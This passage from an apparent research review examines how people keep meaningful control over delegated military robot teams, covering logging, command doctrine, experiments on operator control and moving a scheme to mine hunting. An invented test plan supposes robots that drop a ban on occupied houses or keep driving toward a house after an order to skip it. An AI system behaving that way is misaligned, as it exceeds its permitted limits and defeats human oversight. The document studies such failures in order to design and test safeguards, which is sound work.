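The investigator also has to know which person gave an order. SAIL allows one connection for each user interface, and soldiers who have the same role and use the same handheld may share that connection. The log might then record the source of an order only as "patrol handheld". One person may also use several connections, as a commander does with a handheld and a mission planner. To link each order to a person, soldiers would have to identify themselves to the device before giving it. That is inconvenient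 under fire, so designers might require it only for reserved decisions.

Finally, the record has to include what each team member was allowed to do. SAIL still lacked a permission system, and Haije and colleagues suggest one based on roles that would prevent some team members from performing certain tasks without input from others. An investigator could then compare each decision with the rules that applied at the time. For example, if only the patrol leader could remove a house from the search, the software would block the operator's attempt to drop house 11 and refer the decision to the leader.

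The record would still leave out anything the software has no concept of. In Haije and colleagues' example, the sun sets, the robot's detection rate falls and it misses a child playing nearby. The messages show no detection and contain no information about the light. Developers can add light levels, weather and camera settings to the log, but they cannot anticipate every cause, so photographs and people's own accounts remain necessary.

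People also make some relevant decisions long before the mission. Elands, Huizing and colleagues, also of TNO, give the example of software that estimates collateral damage. Its designers decided which information matters and which is noise, and their choices can influence a commander who knows nothing about them. When many people and programs contribute to an outcome, it is hard to attribute responsibility for it, which ethicists call the "problem of many hands". In the street search, a complete trace would include the person who set the threshold below which a house counts as empty.

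### Control or only a record of it

A complete log could show that the patrol leader pressed the button at minute 28, but not that the leader had a real choice. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish discuss "nominal human control", in which a system includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy or to take the blame. The person has too little time, understanding or influence to make a difference.

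Boardman and McNeish, who work at the British defence laboratory Dstl, use six dimensions from an earlier NATO team to tell real control from nominal control:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change the system's behaviour, either in real time or by setting limits beforehand
- enough time to decide and act
- enough understanding of the situation
- enough understanding of the system's state and the reasons for its recommendations
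- the ability to predict what the system will do and how the environment will affect it

All six are matters of degree. At minute 27 the patrol leader has four options on the screen, but one disappears within a minute. The leader therefore has less freedom of choice than the table suggests, and a log that listed only the options would make that freedom look greater than it was.

Limits set beforehand come closer to control than a log does, because they change what the robot can do. Schraagen (2024) argues that machines only ever have "bounded autonomy", and that this makes meaningful human control over military systems possible. Limits do not guarantee that control, however. A programmer's threshold bounds a robot as firmly as a patrol leader's prohibition, but the leader controls only the limits they know about and understand.

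*Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control* (Van Diggelen, 2019) describes opponents of autonomous weapons who consider limits on a mission insufficient. They want people to control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations", which would require banning fully autonomous weapons. Others argue that battles are becoming too fast for human involvement. Requiring human control of each attack gives people the clearest responsibility for it, but rules out weapons that act after losing contact. Leaving people out of fast battles removes human control in the situations where a mistake spreads fastest.

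### Meaningful human command

Other critics would drop meaningful human control as the standard. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object in *Meaningful Human Command* that the standard assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They also note that experts still disagree about what the term means, and that the UN group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

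Their alternative builds on the distinction between command and control in military doctrine. In Australian doctrine, command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Hepworth and colleagues expect the human role to move from control to command as robots become more capable.

The model for this is mission command, which originated in the Prussian army and is now NATO's overall command philosophy. A commander states the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and trusts subordinates to use their initiative. The commander also assigns roles and responsibilities, sets rules and constraints, and monitors progress. The patrol leader has done something like this for the robots, so the approach fits delegation well. It also suits a mission in which the radio may fail, because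 subordinates who know the intent can continue without new orders.

The objection about micromanagement is only partly fair, because the six NATO dimensions also include control through limits set in advance. Boardman and McNeish accept that this is sometimes the only feasible form of control. The complaint about vagueness is stronger. Boardman and McNeish report it too, including the view that the term is too ambiguous to be a basis for law.

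Meaningful human command also has a weakness, because mission command depends on qualities that soldiers have and robots may lack. Under Australian doctrine, mission command requires mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues assess whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, and for several principles they answer "Yes and No", depending on the context. A corporal in UGV 1's place at minute 27 might hear a cry from house 11 and go there at once, knowing that the leader would want it. UGV 1 would do this only if its software could recognise the cry and infer the leader's wishes.

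Command makes it clear who answers for the mission, which is an advantage over spreading responsibility across many people. But a commander can be formally accountable for actions that the team took on its own initiative and that the commander could neither predict nor stop. The doctrine of command is a good guide to what the patrol leader should tell the team before the search, but it doesn't settle whether the leader had enough control to change what happened.

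### Putting the values in beforehand

Elands and colleagues propose moving the hardest decisions away from the commander. Lawmakers would write society's ethical and legal values into a mathematical goal function that weights each value. The government and military authorities would add the strategic goals and the rules of engagement, and the commander would set the mission's goals within those limits. The machine would then calculate which course of action has the best outcome, accounting for uncertainty either by averaging over the possible results or by making the worst case as good as possible. It would explain its choice, which the commander could approve or veto.

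This gives lawmakers time to consider moral questions, and anyone can inspect their answers if the function is public. It also makes responsibility easier to divide, since a court could examine the function, the commander's additions and the manufacturer's tests separately. But because the function relies on weights, enough small gains can outweigh something that should never be given up, as with the commander's priorities in Miller's policies. Elands and colleagues suggest combining the function with fixed rules that must never be broken, which would solve part of this problem.

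Their rule for intervention is more troubling because it could discourage people from intervening when they should. Anyone who overrides the machine's plan is accountable for departing from the limits that lawmakers and military authorities set, and may have to justify this to the judicial authorities. If the patrol leader sees an ambulance that the robot has not recognised, stopping the robot should not put the leader's career at more risk than letting it continue. A fairer rule would require people to give reasons for approving a plan as well as for overriding it.

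### Combining methods of control

Elands and colleagues also describe control as a combination of measures by different people in different roles, and object to the common picture of one person "in" or "on" the loop. NATO's research organisation reached a similar conclusion in *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025). The research group for that report included van Diggelen and Miller.

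The report, which NATO released on 14 January 2026, identifies 17 possible methods of keeping control. According to Nordic Defence Sector, they range from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness and training for organisations. The group treats control as a joint property of people, technology and organisations that needs attention throughout a system's life. It found no universal solution and recommends involving stakeholders from the early stages of design.

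The report uses a "holistic bow-tie model" to relate the methods to one another. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues had described this model earlier in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (2024). It connects a person and a machine to their organisation and society and, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, to larger systems such as Earth and space.

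The broad approach is right about the street search, because the operator needs practice with a failed robot as well as a well-designed screen and software that reports the failure. But a catalogue of 17 methods does not specify which ones a patrol needs or how much of each is enough. Involving more people at more stages also worsens the problem of many hands, unless somebody records what each person decided. Boardman and McNeish accordingly include recording who is responsible for an AI system's effects among the measures to take during deployment.

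The NATO group also used the six dimensions to draft requirements that designers could test. One requires a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act. The brackets mark a value that each project has to fill in, so the vagueness is visible and somebody has to choose a number and defend it.

A response time that is long enough for one machine may be too short when an operator supervises several. Boardman and McNeish warn that people can have control over each system separately and lose it when the systems work together. If UGV 1, UGV 2 and UAV 3 each allow the operator 60 seconds to answer a query, each may pass when tested alone. But if all three send queries at once, the operator has an average of 20 seconds for each answer. Designers therefore have to set the response time for the whole team and limit how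 many queries the machines can send at once.

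## Testing whether delegation keeps people in control

A project has to test people with the robots, or a simulation of them, to find out how many seconds an operator needs to answer three robots at once. The tests need to measure the operator's control as well as mission performance, even though performance is easier to measure. In the street search, the robots could map all twelve houses on time while the operator was asleep, and the patrol would still get a perfect score for mission performance.

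### What a test has to measure

A test of delegation should cover at least the following:

- Mission performance, such as the number of houses searched within the hour.
- Workload, usually with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.
- Situation awareness. The experimenter asks during the mission where the robots are, what they are doing and what they will do next, and counts the correct answers.
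- Calibrated trust, which means relying on a machine as much as its abilities justify. An operator who checks UGV 2's pictures no more often after it has missed two people trusts it too much.
- Felt control, or how far people believe that they were in charge.
- Actual control, or whether they changed what the machine was doing when it mattered.
- Answerability, or whether they can explain afterwards what the team did and accept responsibility for it.

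How much control people feel they have can differ from how much they actually have. In TNO's virtual-reality exercise with robot dogs, van Diggelen and colleagues found that soldiers felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. A robot doing a delegated task spends much of its mission out of sight, so a test that keeps it in view will probably overstate how in control soldiers would feel on a real mission.

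### RoboFlag

RoboFlag is a computer game in which one person supervises a team of simulated robots that tries to capture the flag of an opposing team of the same size. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that used the game with a simple form of Playbook. Participants could send robots to a point on the map (a waypoint), call a play such as patrolling the border, or do both, depending on the experiment.

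In the first experiment, the delegation interface led to more successful and shorter missions when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, although they reported a slightly higher workload.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces, with either four or eight robots. According to Furukawa's *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, the interfaces differed in the type of command (a waypoint, a play, or a "superplay" that combined several plays) and in whether a command went to one robot, a group the participant selected, or the whole team. The most flexible interface let participants choose both the type of command and which robots received it.

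Participants performed better with the flexible interfaces when they had four robots, but not when they had eight. They reported a higher workload with eight robots than with four, and also when they had only waypoints.

Furukawa, who took part in the research, suspected that choosing among so many options was itself a burden, and tested this by simulating an operator 1,000 times for each interface and team size. The model assumed that operators take longer to decide when they have more options, and that they have to step in twice as often with eight robots as with four. The simulated workload largely matched the participants' ratings, but it was much too low for interfaces that commanded all the robots at once until Furukawa assumed that operators step in more often when using them. The explanation is plausible, but the simulation could hardly have contradicted it, because the model already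 assumed the extra burden.

The RoboFlag experiments support letting the operator mix plays with direct commands in the street search, which uses two robots and a drone. An operator directing a patrol of eight vehicles might do better with fewer choices. However, the experiments measured success, time and workload, and a player can win without being able to say what each robot did or why.

### IMPACT

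The US Air Force Research Laboratory led development of IMPACT, a control station from which one operator defends a simulated military base with uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. The operator might call a play for watching a building from the air, and the software then recommends a vehicle and plans its route. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reports evaluations indicating that an operator could effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles this way.

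The first evaluation was a 20-minute mission with six vehicles and 13 plays. Six of the seven volunteers, all from an Air Force base, finished it. A second, more demanding experiment used 12 vehicles and 25 plays. Eight people with military experience trained for a day and then completed four one-hour missions, two with IMPACT and two with a system that had no plays. With IMPACT, they did better on several measures of mission performance, needed significantly fewer mouse clicks and rated the system as more usable.

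These are good results for a small group, and the participants were much closer to real users than most volunteers in this field. But a member of the research team acted as a separate sensor operator, interpreting the camera pictures and reporting what they showed. The experiment therefore supports the claim that one person can task twelve vehicles. Tasking them while also judging what the cameras show is harder, and the street search requires the operator to do both.

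IMPACT also let operators call plays by voice. In the second experiment they did so for only three of 388 plays, partly because the software misrecognised about 23% of words even in phrases it was built to accept. Two operators who used speech forgot to confirm the play straight away and took 14 minutes on average to complete the call.

On a patrol, this would mean that UGV 1 waited outside house 4 for 14 minutes, almost a quarter of the mission, while the operator believed it was searching. A performance score would show only a delay. To find out whether the operator had lost control, an experimenter would have to ask the operator during those 14 minutes what UGV 1 was doing.

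### When the machine gets worse

An interface that works well with capable robots may leave people helpless when the robots fail. The National Academies report calls this the "lumberjack effect". More automation improves performance when it works, but people come to depend on it, so performance may suffer more when it fails. The report adds that the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisors are to know enough to take over.

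The earlier experiments it summarizes suggest that sharing the work only partly solves this problem. People had better awareness with intermediate levels of automation than with full automation, but usually not enough to make up for being out of the loop. Work by Kaber and Endsley suggests that the level of automation mainly affects awareness, while the share of time spent under automation mainly affects workload. A test should therefore vary both. Twenty minutes may be too short for an operator's attention to drift.

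The same report cites evidence that plays reduce workload, even in conditions they weren't designed for. It lists the effect of Playbook-style control on awareness as a research gap. This gap is serious because a supervisor who calls a play and turns to another task may be the last to notice that something is wrong.

A 2023 thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, *How different delegation forms can preserve control in Human Machine Teams*, compared three ways of delegating to a failing machine: giving single tasks, calling plays and setting goals. The experimenter reduced the machine's abilities to different degrees and measured performance, trust, how much control people felt they had and how they attributed responsibility.

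Participants cooked with the machine in a simulated two-dimensional kitchen. Each form of delegation had strengths and weaknesses, and the thesis recommends finding out which form suits which kind of failure, or letting people switch between them. The design is worth copying because it tests delegation when the supervisor is most needed. The results are weak evidence about soldiers, since the participants faced no danger and no enemy. The thesis also measured *experienced* control, which can stay high even when a person misses every fault.

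### TNO's test of control

TNO says it has a laboratory test that measures how much control people have. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues published such a test in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (2025), which divides control into three parts. Subjective control is the feeling of being in charge, normative control is keeping the team within rules set by an outside authority, and moral control is getting the team to act in line with one's own values.

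They ran the experiment in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would have to turn COVID-19 patients away. Twenty-one volunteers from outside medicine played a doctor. In each round they had to send 16 fictitious patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, with three intensive-care beds and six ward beds available. After one round alone, they worked with an AI agent in three ways, in random order:

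- The agent gave information and advice, and the participant decided.
- The participant gave some of the patients to the agent and decided about the rest.
- The agent decided about all the patients, following instructions from the participant beforehand.

For subjective control, participants filled in a questionnaire and said how content they were with four of their earlier decisions. For normative control, the researchers calculated the share of decisions that a medical expert considered compatible with the ethical guidelines. Moral control required a record of each participant's values, so the researchers asked beforehand whether age, gender, marital status or profession should affect priority, and in which direction. A decision scored 1 if it agreed with those values, 0 if it was unrelated and −1 if it went against them. Someone with nine decisions in agreement, four unrelated and three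 against would score

(9 − 3) / 16 = 0.375

Participants felt more engaged, exercised more control and followed the guidelines more closely when the agent advised them or decided about only some of the patients than when it decided about all of them. In that last case, however, they reported a lower moral load, meaning that they struggled less with the choices. A designer who measured only moral load would therefore have picked the arrangement that gave people the least control.

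The participants were mostly young, with an average age of 27, and comfortable with technology. A single expert determined which decisions complied with the guidelines. Van den Bosch and colleagues also acknowledge that a team can follow the rules by coincidence, so compliance is only weak evidence of control. Personal values are an awkward standard for a military test, where normative control should come first, because a patrol leader has to follow the rules of engagement even when disagreeing with them.

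A better test of actual control gives people a machine that will do the wrong thing unless they stop it. In *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, participants did a similar triage task with either a biased or an unbiased agent. When the agent gave them data but no explanations, they did not compensate for its bias, and the team's decisions were biased too. For the street search, an experimenter could make UGV 1 worse at detecting people in one type of house and see whether the operator starts checking those houses more carefully.

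### A score that depends on the weakest part

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) combined felt and observed control in one score. Its 72 participants, recruited from a university and personal contacts, rescued victims from simulated burning offices with the help of two AI agents. For each decision, such as whether to send firefighters in for an injured person, the agents estimated moral sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6. The less autonomous agent left decisions above 3.5 to the participant, while the more autonomous one left only those above 5.0. Participants could always take a decision back or hand it over.

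The researchers measured five things, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1: felt control (a), awareness of the situation (b), understanding of the agent (c), appropriate intervention (d) and acceptance of moral responsibility (e). The final score was the lowest of them:

control = min(a, b, c, d, e)

Suppose an operator scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.85 and 0.9. The average is 0.75, but the control score is the lowest of the five, 0.3, because the operator does not understand what the machine is doing. Combining the scores this way is sensible because feeling confident cannot make up for not knowing where a robot is going.

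By this measure, participants had significantly more control over the less autonomous agent. They also placed more moral trust in it and agreed more with how it divided the decisions. When the agents explained the possible consequences of a decision, participants took back more decisions, but their control scores did not rise significantly. The most common reason for a low score was poor understanding of the agent (39% of cases).

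The measure of appropriate intervention somewhat favours the less autonomous agent. The researchers counted a failure to take back a decision rated between 4.2 and 5.0 as a missed intervention, and only the more autonomous agent kept decisions in that range. They took the 4.2 limit from a survey in which people stopped feeling comfortable with machines making decisions rated above that level. Setting the limit elsewhere might change the result.

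Regardless of that limit, only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference between the two agents, although one left about 71% of the decisions to people and the other left 19%. Almost half the participants therefore could not have told a commander which agent was making most of the moral decisions. Of the 38 who noticed a difference, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent.

Van Tuijn and colleagues list a related danger, mode confusion, as one disadvantage of their mixed design for uncrewed boats. Operators may misunderstand who is in control when some actions need approval and others do not. A test can check for this by asking operators during a mission, "If you do nothing now, will the robot go in?"

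### Soldiers, cadets and language models

*Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, by Aldridge, Errico and colleagues, describes a 2025 pilot study at the US military academy at West Point. Twenty-two people (eight Army personnel, six cadets and eight civilians) moved four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation. In one condition they placed a separate waypoint for each robot. In the other they placed one waypoint for the whole group, and the robots kept the formation themselves. Every 30 seconds a researcher asked them a yes-or-no question about the situation.

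| Average result | A waypoint for each robot | One waypoint for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the situation | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Formation score (out of 12) | 9.45 | 12 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Time | 4.05 minutes | 4.32 minutes |

The differences in awareness and formation were statistically significant, but those in workload and time were not. Encouragingly, people who delegated more knew slightly more about their surroundings, but the two conditions also used different software, so the screen may have caused part of the difference. The perfect formation score was automatic, the ground was flat and the robots never broke down. Workload was about 14 out of 100 at most, so nobody was under much strain. Aldridge and colleagues chose a simple task as a baseline for harder ones.

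*Prescribing Partnership* tested delegation to a language model in clinical coding, the work of assigning standard codes to medical records. What was delegated depended on how uncertain the model was and how critical the task was. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.74 to 0.82, and people's effort fell by 45%. A patrol could use the same approach, letting a robot handle an empty shed alone but having it call the operator about a doubtful shape in a bedroom. But accuracy and effort measure performance, so these results do not show whether people stayed in control.

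Research is also moving out of the laboratory. *Psychologists on a Mission* (2026) describes intensive field research on how future Army leaders interacted with robot teammates during large, realistic training exercises. Such exercises add the noise, fatigue and competing duties that a desk experiment leaves out, but researchers cannot repeat exactly the same fault with every participant.

### Small samples and faults on cue

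Most of these experiments can detect a large average difference between two interfaces. They are much too small to show that people will reliably catch a dangerous fault. Suppose eight operators, as many as in the second IMPACT experiment, each face one fault and all of them catch it. If the true rate of missed faults is p, the chance of seeing no misses among n operators is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at the usual 95% confidence:

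p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For eight operators, p is about 31%, so even if all eight catch the fault, the test cannot rule out that almost one operator in three would miss it. To lower p to 1%, researchers would need to test 299 operators without a single miss.

Laboratory tests with scripted faults probably overstate how many faults soldiers would catch. Volunteers in an hour-long session expect something to happen, but a soldier may work with UGV 1 for three weeks before it first misclassifies an occupied house as empty. The National Academies report notes that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected and easy to overlook.

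Experimenters can reduce this problem by including many missions in which nothing goes wrong and by keeping participants busy with other work. In a flight simulator at Georgia Tech, Coogan and Feigh varied the workload of 27 participants and the abilities of an AI pilot. Varying both is important because an operator who catches faults when idle may miss them while answering the radio.

### A test plan for the street search

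The following plan and its thresholds are invented. Eighteen pairs of soldiers, each with a patrol leader and an operator, carry out the search with three forms of delegation:

1. Single tasks: the operator sends each robot to one house at a time.
2. Plays: the operator calls a prepared search of the street and fills in the houses and limits.
3. Goals: the patrol leader asks for maps of all twelve houses within 60 minutes, and the robots plan the rest.

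The robots, the screen and the ban on entering occupied houses without permission stay the same, so that only the form of delegation changes. Each pair uses each form twice, once with working robots and once with a hidden fault, in streets with different layouts. Each pair therefore completes six one-hour missions, spread over several days after training. The three forms can come in six orders, and the three faults can rotate among them in three ways, which gives 18 combinations, one for each pair.

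In every fault, a robot heads for a house that it must not enter:

- UGV 1 reports an occupied house as empty, although UAV 3's picture shows somebody at an upstairs window.
- UGV 2's software drops the ban on occupied houses, and the ban disappears from the task summary on the operator's screen.
- UGV 2 accepts an order to skip house 10 but keeps driving towards it.

The pair has a working stop command and 60 seconds between the first visible sign and the robot's arrival at the door. The researchers switch off the software that would normally block the robot at the door, to see what the people can do without it. They run the test in simulation before repeating it in a training village, where actors play the residents and a safety officer can stop the robots.

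| Measure | Method | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Houses searched correctly when the robots work | An average below ten of twelve |
| Workload | NASA questionnaire, and time taken to answer the robots | More than 5% of requests unanswered after 60 seconds |
| Awareness | Two pauses with eight questions each, including what each robot may do without asking | Fewer than 80% correct |
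| Calibrated trust | How often the operator checks a robot's pictures before and after its first visible mistake | No increase after the mistake |
| Felt control | Ratings from 1 to 5 after each mission | Ratings of 4 or 5 from pairs that missed the fault |
| Actual control | Whether the pair stops the robot before the door | Any missed fault |
| Answerability | Interview the next day, compared with the log | The patrol leader cannot explain a decision reserved for people |

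The researchers should also count how often a pair stops a robot that is working properly. Otherwise, an operator who stops everything would get a perfect score for actual control while the search made no progress.

The commander who will use the robots should agree to the thresholds before the first mission, so that nobody can relax them after seeing the results. A form of delegation that fails on any row fails the whole test, so a fast search cannot make up for a missed fault. Even if all 18 pairs stop the robot, the true rate of missed faults could be about 15%, so the patrol also needs the software block at the door, which engineers can test separately in thousands of automated runs. If none of the three forms passes, the robots should wait at every door until a person lets them in.

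## Moving a delegation model to another mission, vehicle or service

Suppose the ground robots pass their test, and the navy asks to use the same scheme for hunting sea mines. Four things could move from the street to the sea:

- the concepts, such as plays, constraints and work agreements
- the software that plans, translates and sends messages
- the operator's skill in giving orders and noticing faults
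- the evidence that people stay in control

Any of these can move without the rest. The navy could keep the idea of a work agreement but rewrite all the software, or install the patrol's software for a crew that has never supervised a robot. The evidence is the hardest to move because it depends on the concepts, software and people together. If any of them changes, the old test results may no longer apply.

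### What TNO learned from building SAIL twice

In 2018 van Diggelen and colleagues described SAIL's modules as "reusable in multiple domains". The claim rested on concepts that seemed to fit several missions. The team had analysed three on paper but built a prototype for only one, the simulated surveillance of a base.

The prototype's modules also depended on each other. The module that decided whether to interrupt the commander needed the output of two others, one that rated an event's relevance and one that estimated how busy the commander was. A navy that wanted only the interruption module would have had to adapt all three.

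By 2021 TNO could no longer maintain the original code, and Haije and colleagues rewrote SAIL in Python. They had found it too slow to make every module general from the start, so they now build what one team needs and add a function to the shared core only once it looks more widely useful. TNO also generalises some of its team design patterns after a project has used them. For a different use, developers extend the ontology and change the translation table.

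Somebody still has to write the semantic anchors and the part of the table for each new vehicle. Haije and colleagues also warn that a shared layer often runs more slowly than software written for one purpose, and that faults may become harder to trace as more applications use it. They left open whether SAIL's services can be both general and widely useful. Barnhoorn and colleagues' work on a frigate shows that DASH's concepts can move to a ship, but it does not settle that question.

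### Playbook and Allied IMPACT

Miller lists Playbook prototypes for combat aircraft, small ground robots, the RoboFlag game and mixed teams of vehicles. Designers can give a soldier and a pilot different screens without changing how the software represents a task, because it interprets every command through the shared task model.

The plays are harder to transfer. Air-combat plays such as Airfield Denial are useless to a ground robot or to a player defending a flag. Each new field needs its own library of tasks, written by people who know the field. The same is true of policies. Miller and colleagues used them to allocate bandwidth on a military network and later to support airline dispatchers during disruptions, but a rule about reconnaissance data does not apply to an airline.

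The play-calling approach of the American IMPACT, which Draper and colleagues had evaluated with simulated vehicles, reappeared in a much larger trial in November 2018, during the Autonomous Warrior exercise at Jervis Bay, Australia. Australian Defence Magazine's *Autonomous Warrior gets underway at Jervis Bay* describes plans for Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States to test a control system called Allied IMPACT, or AIM. Combining the five countries' work was a large software project. SLDinfo's *Shaping an Australian Navy Approach to Maritime Remotes* (2020) calls the trial a joint programme to develop a shared control system that would also connect to the countries' combat systems.

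*Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports that AIM combined 22 components from 14 organisations. One operator used it to manage 17 vehicles, six real and the rest simulated. The researchers evaluated AIM in three live scenarios: countering smugglers, protecting a military unit and responding to an attack on a base.

An experienced AIM operator ran the live trials while seven military and technical experts watched and rated the system. The experts operated AIM only in simulation, in a one-hour mission with 35 tasks. On average, operators completed more than 92% of the mission, and over 95% of their answers to the commander's questions were correct. They took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder and 69 seconds to answer the commander, and they dropped some less important tasks to keep up. The experts' trust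 in AIM varied, which Pongracic and colleagues thought was probably because the system was immature or the experts had a limited understanding of it.

The trial is good evidence that plays can work with new vehicles, new missions and software from several countries. It is weaker evidence about the operator's skill, because newcomers did not control the real vehicles. It also provides little evidence about control when something goes wrong, since the published measures do not include how often an operator stopped a vehicle about to make a mistake.

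The evaluation did not cover mine hunting either. Dstl's *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory participates in the latest unmanned systems* lists mine countermeasures among the planned missions, but Pongracic and colleagues do not include them in their three scenarios. The closest task was in the plan for the smuggling scenario, in which underwater vehicles would find weapons thrown overboard and identify them down to their serial numbers, without the risk of setting off a mine by coming too close.

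### Why laboratory results are hard to carry over

Verhagen and colleagues argue that the way researchers study human-machine teams limits how far their results generalise. The field has no agreed requirements for a good experiment and no central record of its many methods. They give the example of two studies of how people's trust in a machine develops, one using a three-dimensional shooting game and the other a two-dimensional search-and-rescue task. If trust fell further in one study, it would be hard to tell whether the machine's behaviour or the test environment was responsible.

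One proposal is a shared platform with templates for describing studies and test environments in which researchers can change one part at a time. A warehouse simulation already allows some of this. Researchers can make its robot 70% or 100% reliable, give it a human or mechanical form, and have it respond to a mistake by apologising, denying it, promising to improve, explaining itself or doing nothing.

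Shared test environments would make results easier to compare, but not necessarily more relevant to soldiers. If every group used the same warehouse, their results might agree and still be wrong for a minefield. Researchers also need to test the same form of delegation in very different settings to see which results hold in all of them. Verhagen and colleagues note a particular lack of research on teams with several people and several machines, such as the patrol and the mine hunters.

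A separate survey with a similar title, by Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), describes the same gap between the laboratory and practice. It cites an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems. The review found that most of the studies took place in laboratories and had limited applicability to the real world.

### What military standards cover

Armed forces already have common formats for exchanging orders and data with uncrewed vehicles. STANAG 4586, a NATO standard for drone control stations, uses a vehicle-specific module to translate standard messages into each drone's own commands, much as an anchor does in SAIL. It also defines five levels of interoperability, from receiving a drone's data indirectly to controlling the entire flight, including launch and recovery. Because these levels only describe what a control station can do with a drone, two drones at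 the highest level could differ greatly in how much they are allowed to decide.

C2SIM is a standard for exchanging information between command systems, simulations and robots. According to TNO's *C2SIM Server*, it covers how these systems set up a scenario, send orders and requests, and report back. Its data model is an ontology in the Web Ontology Language, which the US Naval Postgraduate School also used for its missions. TNO's *C2SIM in nutshell* explains that the standard leaves developers to choose how to transmit the information and build the systems.

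C2SIM has a general core that developers extend for particular fields. It has an extension for land operations, and Pullen and Corona describe another for autonomous systems. *C2SIM Operationalization Extended to Autonomous Systems* explains how a robotics project followed the standards body's guidelines to develop such an extension. Vehicle-control standards have a similar structure. SAE's *AS6111 JAUS Unmanned Maritime Vehicle Service Set* (2023) adds 12 services for maritime vehicles to a set of movement services that any vehicle can use. Much like TNO, the developers of these standards settled on a shared core with separate additions for each field.

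The most relevant standard for the mine hunters is STANAG 4817, which covers command and control of uncrewed systems in the air, on land and at sea. Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO’s MUS jigsaw* (2025) reports that the standard first covered high-level command systems and later added orders to individual vehicles and reports from them. During a NATO trial in the Baltic in 2025, it gave vehicles a common format for reporting their positions and what they had detected. *Maritime Unmanned Systems Enablers* (2026), from NATO's maritime research centre, CMRE, describes the version used that year as a draft. It also reports that more than 200 vehicles and sensors connected to the centre's network, which supported the standard, in one set of exercises.

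The part of STANAG 4817 closest to delegation is CATL, the Collaborative Autonomy Tasking Layer, which lets different vehicles share tasks when communication is limited. *Introduction to CATL* (2025), a workshop notice from Belgium's Royal Military Academy (RMA), calls it the backbone of the standard and says it is currently most relevant underwater. Munafo's *Experimental Demonstrations of CATL, the Collaborative Autonomy Tasking Layer* (2023) describes simulated and real experiments in which institutes from ten countries and CMRE used CATL for mine countermeasures, anti-submarine warfare and submarine rescue. These experiments are strong evidence that one way of describing tasks can serve several naval missions.

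CATL standardises the messages but not the means of sending them or the software that acts on them. In *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Cosimo, Costa and colleagues (2026) observe that developers typically have to write each control application from scratch for a specific mission, vehicle and communication link. They propose a reusable layer that hides the details of underwater communication from the rest of the vehicle's software.

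Even when vehicles use the same format, their messages may not mean the same thing. One country's vehicle might report a "suspected mine" at 30% confidence, while another's reports one only at 80%. Both messages would be valid, but a commander who treated them alike would misjudge the danger. Countries can also adopt a NATO standard only in part or with reservations, so a crew should find out what an ally's vehicle supports before the mission.

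### A transfer check

Before moving a delegation scheme, a team can list every concept in its orders and ask four questions:

1. Does the concept mean the same in the new mission?
2. Does the new vehicle have a function or setting to which developers can anchor it?
3. Do the conditions it relies on, such as a working radio, still hold?
4. Does the new mission involve anything for which the list has no concept?

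A concept is reusable if the first three answers are yes. If any of them is no but the concept is still relevant, it needs a new definition. The fourth question is for finding missing concepts.

In this invented mission, a commander and an operator aboard a mine hunter have two uncrewed underwater vehicles, UUV 1 and UUV 2, and an uncrewed boat, USV 3. The underwater vehicles have 150 minutes to search twelve lanes of seabed with sonar. Each lane is 1,800 metres long and takes 20 minutes at 1.5 metres per second, plus 2 minutes to turn. If each vehicle searches six lanes, it finishes in

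6 × (20 + 2) = 132 minutes

The next table shows the result of the check for the main concepts.

| Concept | Result | In the mine hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, play and play task | Reusable | The task tree keeps its structure, with lanes instead of houses |
| Obligation and prohibition | Reusable | UUV 1 can have a duty to report or a ban on touching an object |
| Deadline and battery limit | Reusable | The solver does the same calculation with new numbers |
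| "Searched" | New definition | The sonar has covered the lane, with an estimate of the chance that it missed a mine |
| "Safely" | New definition | The vehicle keeps away from the seabed, nets and suspected mines |
| Position | New definition | Satellite navigation does not work under water, so every position needs an estimated error |
| "Stop and wait" | New definition | A stopped vehicle may drift or float up, so it circles or surfaces |
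| Permission to act | New definition | It applies to one suspected mine and lasts long enough for the vehicle to reach it |
| Suspected mine | Missing | The street search has no object that may explode when a vehicle approaches |
| Meeting point | Missing | The vehicle needs a place and time to exchange messages |
| Leaving a lane to regain contact | Missing | The commander has to decide whether the vehicle may do this |

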